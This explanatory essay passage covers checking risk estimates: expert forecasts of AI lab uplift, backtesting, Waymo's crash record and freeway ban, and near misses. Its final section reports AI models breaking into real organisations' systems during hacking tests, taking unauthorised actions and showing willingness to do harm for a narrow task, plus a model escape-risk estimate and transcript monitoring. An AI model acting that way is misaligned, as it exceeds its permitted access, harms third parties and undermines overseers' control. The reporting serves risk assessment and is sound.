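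Nobody can usefully score the 0.3% or the 1.5%, because even 50 years without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by less than two to one. But the participants also forecast when a model would match the virologists, and most expected this after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the comparison in April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists.

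Concluding that the risk is now 1.5% assumes that the experts were right about what the capability leads to, although they were badly wrong about when it would arrive. They also tied their estimate to a test score, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found little practical gain for beginners from models that did well on such tests.

The institute also asked people to forecast that trial's results, and this time they erred in the opposite direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares 77 people's forecasts with the share of beginners who completed all three core tasks.

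| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. This ranking is tentative because the groups were small. Across the two studies, experts expected AI to pass a written test later than it did and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so correcting all expert forecasts in one direction would be a mistake.

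Accuracy in forecasting the trial was only weakly related to estimates of the final harm. Before the results, the middle half of all estimates for a large outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

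Scoring a step can therefore validate the estimate of that step and expose assessors who are careless about it, but it can't validate estimates of later steps, such as whether a successful beginner would go on to cause an epidemic. Parry and colleagues also report that estimates moved much closer together in the second round. The participants may have learned from the trial, but they had also seen one another's forecasts.

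The participants made forecasts that others can score later. They expect 7% of beginners with AI to complete the tasks if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

### Applying the method to past cases

Assessors can also apply a method to a past case as if they did not know the outcome. This tests whether the method finds the right scenarios, which counting accidents cannot show. For example, a team could receive only what OpenAI knew in June 2026 about its test environments and list the ways a model might cause harm. If no scenario resembled the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, the method would have missed a real pathway.

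Testing a method on past cases is difficult because the assessors may remember the outcomes, and a language model may have been trained on news reports of them. The cases also have to include systems that never caused trouble, because a method that flags nine of ten past accidents is no better than guessing if it also flags 900 of 1,000 harmless systems.

Cases used to build a model can't test it fairly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, converts capability results into risk estimates with a simple model that draws partly on historical cases. An assessor could set aside half the cases before building a similar model, then test the model on them. But there are so few bioterrorist attacks to study that half may be only a handful.

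### Waymo's crash record and California's freeway ban

Assessments of driverless cars can draw on a large number of ordinary accidents, which most AI risk assessments can't. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 180, which is 82% fewer. Because these counts are large, the plausible range due to chance is only about 80% to 85%.

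The choice of comparison affects the result more than chance does. Waymo raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the two analyses disagree about where the reduction is greatest. The institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).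 Waymo's data on injury crashes show a reduction of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The analyses cover different mileage and may count different crashes, so both could be right. Still, Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in the two cities, and most of the difference between its two reductions comes from a human rate that is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Anyone quoting a reduction for one city should check how the analysts calculated the human rate.

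Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because even this record covers too few miles. If its cars had been in no fatal crashes over 271 million miles, the upper bound on their rate of fatal crashes would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads as a whole.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

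The 82% figure and the ban can both be reasonable, because they concern different roads. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a statistical test. The regulator did not ban the surface-street service, which still provides more than half a million rides a week.

The regulator also had evidence that a repair had failed. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes an earlier recall of Waymo's software after 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May. Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and began to bring the rides back in late July. When its cars entered another closure in November, the regulator could conclude without a crash rate that the changes hadn't worked.

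The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, because it would send their passengers back to human drivers. Nobody has the data to show this yet, and a car entering a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several workers. A temporary ban that Waymo can end by showing that its cars recognise roadworks and emergency vehicles seems a fair response to that uncertainty.

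Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing. A long record can hide a recent decline in safety. If the newest version had driven the last 10 million miles and crashed as often as people do, the overall reduction in crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Comparing predicted with observed incidents can validate an average rate for common harms under past conditions. A buyer or regulator also needs figures for the current version, even though the smaller sample makes them less certain.

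### Near misses and Anthropic's revised rating

California acted on near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. They happen more often than accidents, so checking an estimate against them takes less data. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that a model escapes and does serious damage, because the model would have to get past two barriers that each fail once in 100 years. Checking that one barrier fails no more than once in 100 years takes about 300 system-years without a failure, compared with 30,000 without an accident to check the overall estimate directly. The developer has to record every failure of either barrier, even when the other held. But the estimate also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which separate records of each can't confirm.

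Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how near misses can change a risk assessment. In February it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "very low". On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

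Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected services, and that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. Anthropic suspended all hacking tests that could reach the public internet. Two weeks later, it raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

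The incidents weaken the reasons for the February rating but don't refute it, since none was a catastrophe and the models had been told that the targets weren't real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A wrongly connected network can't explain everything, because Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

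Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its first search scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from that missed set, dating from January 2026. Its files therefore already contained evidence against the "very low" rating when it published that rating in February.

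Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. The review also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models' behaviour. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR.

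A count of near misses depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searched for them. A developer that reports four after searching 481 million transcripts may be safer than one that reports none, so a customer comparing the two should ask how many records each searched and whether the search could find incidents the developer already knew about.
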